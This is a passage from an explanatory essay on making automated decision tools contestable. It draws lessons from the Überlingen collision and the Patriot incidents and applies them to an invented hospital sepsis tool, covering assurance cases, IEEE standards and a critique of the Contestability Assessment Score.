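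The controller did not know that TCAS had given the crew the opposite instruction. He repeated his own and told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not yet show the Boeing's descent. He was also working alone at two desks, because managers had for years allowed the second controller to rest on quiet nights.

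The Tupolev's manual supported both sides of the argument in the cockpit. It described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The BFU found the international rules also incomplete and partly contradictory. It assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. A rule that the controller always prevails might therefore also have prevented this collision, if both crews had followed it. The greatest danger came from the two crews following different rules. There were still good reasons to prefer TCAS, which coordinates both aircraft and had more current data than the controller. In the dark, neither crew could judge the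 other's altitude by eye. Three months later, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of US Patriot air defence batteries challenged their system too little, and the batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts the two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements. Software that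 mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two wrong targets over that many sorties.

The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control of Patriot, whereas the BFU wanted pilots to obey TCAS. Both recommendations make sense. A pilot who disobeys TCAS endangers a second crew that is relying on him to comply, and he usually has no better information than the system. A Patriot operator may have time to check an ambiguous target against other information, and a hit is irreversible. Yet Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles happen too fast for operators to control each step. A hospital or an air force should therefore limit real-time challenges only where a delay or a lone dissenter is more dangerous than a wrong instruction, and should state when the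 limit applies.

In exchange, people need a way to challenge the rule before anyone has to rely on it. EUROCONTROL was still preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided at Überlingen. The bulletin describes an earlier event in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and advises all crews to follow TCAS. Hawley warned Patriot's developers in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". Users also need to practise the rule. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never rehearsed a response in a simulator.

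Every use of the rule must be open to review afterwards, which requires records from all sides. The BFU recommended transmitting TCAS instructions automatically to controllers and recording background sound at their desks. Investigators of the Patriot incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

On the hypothetical sepsis ward, a nurse normally has minutes to decide and can examine the patient, so she need not be required to obey the tool. The rule could be: "The nurse decides whether to call a doctor, with or without an alert. After an alert, she must examine the patient first. If she and the doctor disagree, either may call the consultant." The last sentence gives recourse to someone in the position of the Tupolev's copilot, who questioned the descent twice and was ignored.

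### Days: reviewing the case

A reviewer needs to see what the tool showed at the time and what the user knew. The record of a disagreement should therefore contain the readings, the score, the versions of the model and the rules, a copy of the screen, what the nurse did, why she objected, and what later happened to the patient. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, by Maoro and Geierhos (2025), describes a prototype for analysing police reports and identifies three needs: information, interactive controls and quality assurance. A hospital that lets staff correct a score but never studies the corrections lacks quality assurance.

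*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* recommends that people who use a language model to interpret texts keep the defensible alternative interpretations and the evidence for each. The hospital should likewise keep the nurse's account with the tool's, even if the reviewer rejects it, because someone who later reads five rejected objections to the same blood test together may judge them quite differently.

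A log of overrides does not capture every error. The same paper distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Neither produces an override, so each month the safety team should also review a random sample of accepted alerts and of patients for whom the tool gave no alert.

The reviewer should be a clinician who took no part in the case and does not answer to the person who chose the tool. An engineer can help trace the cause. The reviewer should first read what the staff knew at the time, and learn the outcome afterwards. After the F-18 incident, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A nurse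 who expects that kind of review will be reluctant to report her mistakes.

The burden of proof should depend on what the challenger wants. To start a review, she should only have to state her grounds and offer whatever evidence she has. The hospital must then produce the records, because only it holds them. If it has lost a reading that would have settled the question, the reviewer should resolve that point in her favour. Anyone, including the hospital, who wants to change a rule for all patients has to meet a higher standard and show that the change would do more good than harm.

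The hospital requires the safety team to answer her within two working days. The answer should state whether the team accepts her ground for the challenge, what evidence it used, what it has corrected, and whether anyone will consider a wider change. If the evidence is inconclusive, the team should say so and keep the case open, because recording it as a rejection would hide it from later searches.

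### Months: when what matters has changed

Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, propose using challenges to discover considerations that a system's designers missed or that have become important since. They base this on the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance which facts are relevant to an action. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot's designers then build a second one that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while this robot is still calculating trivial ones.

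Designers of real systems face the same difficulty, and relevant facts also change after the design is finished. Kuilman and colleagues mention a navigation system that sent drivers through Californian wildfires. Statistical monitoring can detect some changes, such as a rise in patients' average age, but not that staff or patients now care about something nobody recorded. An objection from one of them can reveal that.

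After a challenge, designers can change the system's context, its goal or what the paper calls its "saliency". The context is the data and circumstances the system takes into account. Designers of the invented sepsis tool might add the list of medicines to its data after repeated challenges about patients on beta blockers. They could change the goal, for instance, by altering the harm ratio behind the threshold. Saliency refers to the patterns the system picks out, and designers could change these so that a routine blood test before surgery no longer counts as a sign of infection. One complaint may be grounds for any of the three changes, so somebody has to investigate before choosing.

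Kuilman and colleagues want designers to make these changes themselves. Software that updated itself after each complaint would again face the frame problem of determining which facts are relevant. The researchers also recommend recording why designers made each choice, so that later designers can revise it.

The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment shows that challenges detect such changes early enough. It also depends on people noticing problems and reporting them. A hospital could make it more practical by setting a trigger, such as three challenges on the same ground within a month or a single challenge after serious harm. The random samples would cover some problems that nobody reports.

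A known fault may also go unfixed. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) describes how a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile in 1991, and 28 soldiers died. The software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the system for so long without restarting it.

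Ding attributes the failure to the distance between the Army's users and the software contractors. He argues more generally that accidents are more likely when operators can give feedback only during final testing, too late to change the basic design. He recommends shorter development cycles with more user contact. For the invented hospital, that would mean regular meetings between ward nurses and the supplier's engineers. The engineers should also disclose every fault they know about.

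### Why a general correction is a safety change

Correcting a system faster can create new dangers, as the second Patriot shootdown shows. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired. They kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, but with the system still in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire at once, and it destroyed the F-18.

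A correction to advice can do similar damage. In the invented ArgEval example, lowering the lactate score for everyone would have removed another patient's recommendation for antibiotics. Suppose the invented hospital accepts a doctor's complaint about alerts for patients with asthma and suppresses any alert caused mainly by their fast breathing. The system may then give no alert for a patient with asthma who is breathing fast because of pneumonia.

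Before release, engineers should run regression tests, which replay old cases to check that a change has not broken anything that worked. The cases should include patients from every ward, known cases of sepsis, and every challenge the hospital has accepted. Otherwise, a new correction may undo an earlier one without anyone noticing.

Clinicians should read each case in which an alert appears or disappears, because totals can hide serious harm. Suppose the asthma exception removes 30 false alarms but misses two cases of sepsis. If a missed case counts as four times as bad as a false alarm, the change still looks beneficial, because the two missed cases are equivalent to only eight false alarms. But a clinician who reads those two cases may notice that both patients had a high temperature. Limiting the exception to patients with a normal temperature could then catch both cases and still remove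 most of the false alarms.

If the correction changes a written rule, the hospital also has to recheck the whole rule set for conflicts and gaps. Each release needs a version number, a list of changes with reasons, and the name of the person who approved it. Without that record, nobody could tell which rules produced an earlier alert.

Finally, the hospital needs a tested way to restore the previous version within minutes. Restoring it could remove patients from the nurses' screens if only the new version had raised alerts about them, so staff should review those patients first.

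In the United States, a supplier of medical software can agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, how the supplier will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the supplier can make those changes without applying again for each one, as long as it follows the plan. For the sepsis tool, the supplier might be allowed to set thresholds between 5 and 30 per cent after specified tests.

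Such a plan could speed up answers to foreseeable challenges. It would help less with an unexpected problem, such as finding that the tool needs the list of medicines, unless the supplier had included that change. The plan also doesn't give a nurse the right to demand a change. The hospital would have to include that right in its contract and ask to see the plan before buying.

### From a bedside objection to a new threshold

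Suppose the invented hospital opens a ward for kidney transplant patients and leaves the alert threshold at 20 per cent. These patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems. One night, a nurse finds a man on the ward drowsy and shivering. His score is 14 per cent, so the system gives no alert. She calls a doctor anyway, and the doctor starts antibiotics. Tests later confirm that the man has sepsis.

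The next morning, the nurse challenges the missing alert, arguing that the tool does not account for the transplant drugs. The safety team replies within two working days that the readings were correct, but that one case cannot show whether the score was too low or the threshold too high. Because the team has received two similar challenges that month, it refers the question to the committee responsible for the threshold.

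The team examines the records of 400 earlier transplant patients. Of these, 60 scored between 10 and 20 per cent, and 9 of the 60 (15 per cent) developed sepsis. This is about what the scores predicted, so the team finds no sign that the tool underestimates the risk. The nurse's ground was probably mistaken, but her case raises a good question about the rule. The transplant doctors argue that a missed case is worse on this ward because infections can spread faster and a patient may lose the new kidney.

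With a threshold of 10 per cent, the tool would have found the 9 extra cases and caused 51 more false alarms. At the usual ratio, which treats a missed case as four times as harmful as a false alarm, the benefit is 36 units and the added harm is 51. At nine to one, the benefit rises to 81. The committee consults nurses and former patients, adopts the higher ratio and approves the new threshold within its 30-day limit.

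The engineers then replay old cases and find a fault. If a transplant patient moves to intensive care, his threshold returns to 20 per cent, because the system stores the setting by ward. The engineers move the setting to the patient's record and rerun the tests. For two weeks, the new version runs in the background without alerting anyone, while the safety team compares its results with the old version's. The hospital then releases the new version, and will restore the old one if nurses take longer than fifteen minutes to answer more than one alert in ten.

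The nurse receives a second reply explaining that her challenge led the committee to change the threshold, but not for the reason she gave. The committee also schedules a review after six months, because with only 60 patients, the true rate of sepsis in that group could be between about 8 and 26 per cent. At 8 per cent, the extra alerts would do slightly more harm than good.

### How the procedure can fail

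The overrides and reports may go unread. Before 2003, the radio system that identified friendly aircraft to the Patriot missile system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair. The hospital could require a named manager to report every month how many challenges are unanswered and how old the oldest is. This report should go to the hospital's board, because a manager who has ignored the challenges is unlikely to act on a reminder that nobody else sees.

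Some people will challenge alerts in bad faith. For example, a doctor might dispute valid alerts because he wants fewer calls at night. Reviewers should still check the reasons he gives, because an alert can be wrong even if his motive is selfish. If they reject 28 of his 30 challenges, a senior colleague should speak to him, but the hospital should not block him from making more, since the next one may be right. Requiring people to give a reason that somebody can check will deter many empty complaints without deterring a worried nurse.

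Honest challenges can also distort the system if some groups complain more than others. Suppose day staff dispute 40 of 400 alerts and night staff dispute 5 of 400. If reviewers examine 50 random alerts from each shift and find five faults in each sample, night staff probably dispute fewer alerts because they have less time or confidence to object, not because the tool works better at night. The hospital should then set its priorities by the faults in the samples and the harm they cause, and ask the night staff what stops them from reporting.

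Reviewers may also defer to the tool. At Überlingen, the controller's second instruction reassured the crew that they were right to descend, although he was still working from the same incomplete information. Similarly, a reviewer who reruns the sepsis model and gets the same score has no new evidence. He should judge the patient's condition from the notes before he sees the score, and record that judgement. The hospital can also send reviewers occasional practice challenges with known answers, half of which are valid. A reviewer who rejects nearly all the valid ones needs retraining or replacing, even if he replies quickly.

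## Judging whether the requirements are met

An assessor deciding whether to accept the hypothetical sepsis tool may receive hundreds of pages of test results, rule checks and committee minutes. None of these documents proves by itself that nurses can challenge the tool and get it corrected. The assessor needs an argument that connects the documents to that conclusion, and must find where that argument could fail.

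### Assurance cases

An assurance case makes a claim about a system in a stated setting, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The UK offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The practice has since spread to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases for the most advanced models a research topic in 2024.

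Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Notes at the side define the terms and describe the setting. The reasons are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them, so a good argument also lists the doubts that would defeat it.

Suppose the hospital claims that its nurses will catch most of the tool's errors, because they caught 80 per cent of the errors in the planted-error test. An assessor might doubt the evidence if only day staff took the test. She might doubt the reasoning, because people are more alert in a test than at work. Or she might reject the claim itself if last month's records contain nine errors that nobody noticed. The hospital then has to answer each doubt or make a narrower claim, such as one that covers only day shifts.

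*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims and arguments used in safety cases. Some claims hold only under stated constraints, for example that a tool is safe only while nurses keep making their usual rounds. Some arguments rest on a comparison, such as patients' outcomes with and without the tool. Others infer safety from compliance with a recognised standard, and these are weaker because a tool can comply and still fail on a particular ward.

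The team that wants approval usually writes the case that the requirements are met, so it has a motive to play down doubts. The assessor should list her own doubts before she reads the team's.

### An assurance case for ethics

Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. Their template, PRAISE, supports the claim that using a system for a given purpose in a given setting will be ethically acceptable. They consider the use ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The claim is about use because a well-designed system can be misused, and good use cannot make up for unethical development.

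The argument draws on four principles from medical ethics. The team lists who benefits from the system, who bears its remaining risks, and whose autonomy it constrains. It then compares the three lists to assess the fourth principle, justice. Transparency has only a supporting role, which is to help people judge the other claims. It covers both how the system works and what the people who built it decided.

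The team starts the comparison by checking that no group bears risk without any benefit, that no group with only a minimal benefit goes uncompensated, and that nobody's autonomy is unduly constrained. If the team cannot meet all three conditions, Porter and colleagues would not deploy the system, however much other people gain. The team also checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people discuss what remains and adjust the plan until all of them can accept it.

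The veto could stop the hypothetical sepsis tool. If the tool gives low scores to patients with dementia, and nurses spend more time answering other patients' alerts, then patients with dementia bear a risk and gain nothing. That objection would stand even if outcomes improved on average across the ward.

PRAISE is appealing but hard to use. Porter and colleagues illustrate it only with an imagined robo-taxi service, and they acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure several of the harms and benefits. The result also depends on who takes part in the discussion, so they recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful interests from dominating.

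### What explanations add to a safety case

Safety engineers normally test software against a specification written in advance. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that machine learning often has no such clear specification, and that people cannot readily inspect what the model has learned. Explanations might partly make up for this. Their case study was a model that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. According to the review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), they found that explanations, particularly counterfactual examples and lists of the most important inputs, were useful for checking safety at several stages of development.

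Freiesleben and colleagues found such methods of limited value for contesting decisions, but an engineer looking for faults in a model does not have to prove that any one decision was wrong. An explanation can therefore support a claim about what the model relies on, but not the claim that nurses will catch errors, because in several experiments explanations did not help users do so.

Health software in the English National Health Service already needs a safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how staff control it. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) argues that current frameworks offer no consistent way to include transparency in these documents, and proposes making explainability a routine part of them. An entry for the sepsis tool might read: "Hazard: the explanation names the wrong reading, so the nurse rechecks the temperature when the blood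 pressure is at fault. Control: after every update, engineers change each reading in 200 old cases and confirm that the explanation matches the change in the score."

### What IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001 require

An assessor may encounter two standards from the engineering association IEEE. One of them, IEEE 7000, covers the design process. As IEEE (2021) summarises it, an organisation works with selected stakeholders to identify and rank values, then traces those values into requirements and a design based on ethical risks. An assessor of the sepsis tool could ask for records linking a value, such as not overlooking patients who cannot describe their symptoms, to a requirement and then to a feature of the tool. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), states that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness. Complete records therefore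 show that the organisation considered a value, but they do not establish that the tool works in line with it.

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard whose scope includes systems that recommend medical diagnoses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, that an assessor can check objectively. There are five levels for each category of stakeholder, including users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The standard defines what to test but contains no advice for designers on how to pass.

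A hospital can meet both standards and still reject every valid challenge, because documenting values and showing how a system works do not oblige anyone to correct it.

### The Contestability Assessment Score

Moreira and colleagues try to measure contestability directly. Their Contestability Assessment Score (CAS) comes from a questionnaire on eight properties. The assessor divides the points for each property by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight results:

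CAS = Σ *λ*ₚ × *s*ₚ / *s*ₚᵐᵃˣ.

Here *s*ₚ is the number of points for property *p*, *s*ₚᵐᵃˣ the maximum, and *λ*ₚ the weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

The table shows the scores for two systems. One is a hospital system from the paper's case studies that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, and the other is an invented sepsis tool. The sepsis tool uses a readable model, and anyone may challenge it for free. A committee answers challenges politely and on time, but for three years it has rejected all of them, including the valid ones.

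| Property | Weight | What earns full marks | X-ray system | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that is readable by design | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End users can contest, not only experts | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed, accessible, lasting and documented logs that also track errors | 0.072 | 0.120 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard | 0.120 | 0.120 |
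| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Developers can regularly retrain or update the system in response to feedback | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten features, such as deadlines and support in several languages | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 | 0.979 |

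The invented tool scores 0.979 although no challenge has ever changed an outcome. It gets full marks for adaptivity because its developers can retrain the model, though they never do. A stricter assessor could give it no points for adaptivity, but the total would still be 0.879. The hospital also gets a point for publishing the success rate of challenges, which is zero. Moreira and colleagues include this rate in their formal definition of contestability but not in the score.

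A second invented tool is a black box without explanations. Staff and patients can phone a named doctor, who corrects confirmed errors within an hour, and the supplier retrains the model every quarter. It scores 0.478, with half marks for its logs, an internal audit and four of the ten features that make contesting easy. The first tool scores higher, so an assessor who relied on the totals would choose it even though nobody can get it corrected.

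The published totals also need checking. Moreira and colleagues report 0.44 for a bank's loan-scoring system and 0.32 for a news recommender, but the rows in their tables add up to 0.513 and 0.376. They report 0.927 for an improved version of the X-ray system, but this includes the full 0.12 for openness, which scored one point out of two. Counting half of the 0.12 gives the correct total of 0.867.

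The definition of a safeguard also differs between the main text, where it means protection against retaliation or harm for people who contest a decision, and the questionnaire, where it means a mechanism that prevents harmful decisions. The bank offers no guarantee against retaliation, yet its system receives the only available point.

**Self-assessment.** The organisation fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are subjective. Other questionnaires have a similar limit, including the *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), which asks whether users can contest decisions and how the organisation reviews them. An assessor can make the answers more reliable by submitting a challenge herself or, if a hospital claims that anyone can object, by asking a patient's relative to submit an objection on a Sunday.

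Moreira and colleagues order the weights by arguing that some properties depend on others, for example that openness depends on explainability. Many sets of weights fit that order, and the choice among them can change which system scores higher. Suppose tool A has a readable model, but users rate its explanations at 25 out of 50, and it has two of the ten features that make contesting easy. Tool B has only post hoc explanations, but users rate them at 40, and it has nine of the features. The tools are otherwise equal. With the published weights, A leads by 0.08. Weights of 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.115 for the four levels of importance keep the same order and also add up to 1, but they put B ahead by 0.045.

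The weight of 0.30 for explainability is particularly hard to defend, given what Freiesleben and colleagues found. A system gets half of it, 0.15, just for having post hoc explanations, which is more than it could get from all ten features for easy contestation and perfect user ratings combined. The questionnaire gives the same 0.15 for generated text that imitates an explanation without access to the model's reasoning.

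In a weighted sum, strength on one property makes up for failure on another. A system that let nobody contest anything would lose the marks for openness and ease but could still score 0.81. The veto in PRAISE is a better model for safety-critical work. The hospital could set minimums for the few things contestability requires: each affected group has a way to challenge, somebody keeps the necessary records, and valid challenges change outcomes. It should not set a minimum for every property, since a strict one for explainability would exclude the black box whose errors a doctor corrects within an hour. Once a system meets the minimums, the eight separate scores are still useful for finding what to improve.

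### Measuring outcomes instead

An assessor can also measure whether errors get corrected. Four measures cover most of the process, and an organisation can manipulate all of them.

The share of planted errors that users catch shows whether they can spot the errors they would need to challenge. A hospital can inflate this share by planting obvious errors, choosing its best nurses or training them on the test cases. The assessor should therefore choose the errors and draw the participants at random from the rota. She also needs to know how often participants reject correct advice.

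The share of valid challenges that reviewers uphold shows whether the procedure works for people who use it. The hospital can make this share 100 per cent by counting a challenge as valid only if its own reviewers accepted it, so independent clinicians should reread a random sample that includes rejected challenges. Reviewers could also score 100 per cent by upholding every challenge, so the assessor should send them some invalid practice challenges. A small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If reviewers uphold all of 20 valid challenges, it could still be as low as about 86 per cent.

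Time to correction is easy to distort by choosing when to start and stop measuring, or by leaving out unresolved cases. Suppose a hospital receives ten valid challenges, corrects eight within a day and leaves two unresolved for three months. If it counts only completed corrections, it can report that none took longer than a day. Time to correction should be measured from when somebody first reports the problem until the corrected version is in use, and the results should include every open case and its age.

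The rate at which faults recur after correction shows whether repairs last. The hospital can lower this rate by counting each new case as a different fault, or by discouraging staff from reporting the same problem twice. It could also suppress every alert of the kind that caused complaints, including correct ones. Reviewers should therefore check randomly chosen records for the old fault, in addition to using new complaints and the regression tests run after each release.

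A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. In the earlier invented example, nurses encountered 160 planted errors, noticed 130, disputed 50 and got 45 corrected. The hospital could truthfully report that 90 per cent of disputed errors were corrected, although only 28 per cent of all the planted errors were. The assessor should ask for all four counts.

Comparisons between hospitals will be rough for now. Even for explanations, which researchers have studied much longer, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report that experts at a 2025 seminar still saw a need for standardised metrics. Real challenges arise only after deployment. Until then, an assessor has only planted errors and practice challenges to judge by, so her first approval should be limited in time and place.

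### A short argument for the sepsis tool

The invented hospital might claim, "On the surgical ward, with the current model, the 20 per cent threshold and the usual nursing rounds, staff can find the tool's harmful errors and get them corrected in time, and the tool follows rules the hospital can defend." All the results in the table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
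|---|---|---|
| The screen shows what produced an alert. | In 200 old cases, changing the readings named on the screen changed the score as expected. | Rare combinations of readings may behave differently. |
| Nurses notice wrong alerts. | They caught 88 per cent of those planted in the test. | They knew that some of the advice would be wrong. |
| **Weakest step:** nurses notice missed cases. | They caught 72 per cent of those planted in the test. | The test made them judge every patient, but nothing on the ward draws attention to a patient without an alert. |
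| Valid challenges lead to corrections in time. | Reviewers upheld 19 of 20 valid practice challenges and rejected 18 of 20 invalid ones, all by the deadline. | Nurses may not report the errors they notice. |
| The tool follows the written rules. | Engineers checked the rules for conflicts and compared every logged score with them. | A proxy may be wrong, as when routine antibiotics count as treatment for sepsis. |
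| The hospital can defend the rules. | The committee recorded the harm ratio, its reasons and one nurse's objection. | Two former patients cannot represent everyone affected. |

The doubt about missed cases is the most serious because it undermines the reasoning, not just the size of the result. A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise figure for nurses who have been told to look at a patient, but it would not show whether they look when the tool gives no alert.

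Much of the better evidence the assessor needs can come only from the ward, so it could be reasonable to accept the tool on one ward for three months rather than refuse it, as long as the hospital doesn't reduce the nursing rounds. Each month, clinicians would review 300 randomly chosen records in which the tool gave no alert. If the tool should have given an alert in 2 per cent of these records, they would find about 18 missed cases in three months. For each one, they would check whether a nurse had called a doctor or recorded that she was worried.

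The hospital requires nurses to catch at least 60 per cent of each kind of error. If they did so on the ward, they would notice six or fewer of the 18 cases in only about two of every hundred such trials. A result that low should end the approval. The assessor should also set a limit for stopping early, because patients should not have to wait three months if the first reviews find serious harm.

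### When the requirements conflict

The sepsis tool's rule for dying patients is easy to read. If a patient has chosen comfort care only, the tool records the score and gives no alert. The rule is also too crude, because some of these patients would refuse intensive care but would want antibiotics for a painful infection.

The committee drafts a longer rule with four exceptions, which matches patients' wishes more closely. In an invented trial, 19 of 20 nurses can predict whether the tool will sound an alert under the short rule, but only 11 can under the long one. The long rule improves normative alignment but makes the tool less interpretable. It may also make the tool less contestable, because a nurse who cannot tell which exception applied will struggle to dispute it.

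Some of this conflict comes from the display. If the screen named the exception that applied, a nurse would not have to remember all four. The hospital should test that version before it gives up either aim. If most nurses still cannot follow the long rule, the short rule is safer, though cruder, because somebody will see its mistakes. The committee could keep the short rule and have the system message the palliative care team whenever the rule suppresses an alert.

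Detailed logs help people challenge a decision but may expose other patients' data, so the hospital could give a family its own relative's record and let an independent reviewer see the rest. Contestability can also weaken normative alignment. If each ward wins a few exceptions, the tool may gradually depart from the harm ratio the committee approved, even though every exception seemed sensible. The committee should therefore judge each exception on its merits and, after every few changes, recalculate the ratio that the rules imply.

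Whatever the hospital chooses, it should record the options, the measured effects of each, who loses by the choice, and what would reopen it. In their robo-taxi example, Porter and colleagues imagine residents accepting the service on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders if the air falls below an agreed standard. The hospital's entry could work in the same way:

"We kept the short rule for patients who have chosen comfort care only, and added a message to the palliative care team. The longer rule matched patients' wishes better, but 9 of 20 nurses could not predict what it would do. Our choice may mean that patients with a painful infection wait longer for treatment. The palliative care nurse disagreed and preferred the longer rule. The medical director approved this decision. We will reconsider it in six months, or at once if any patient waits more than an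 hour for a reply to the message."
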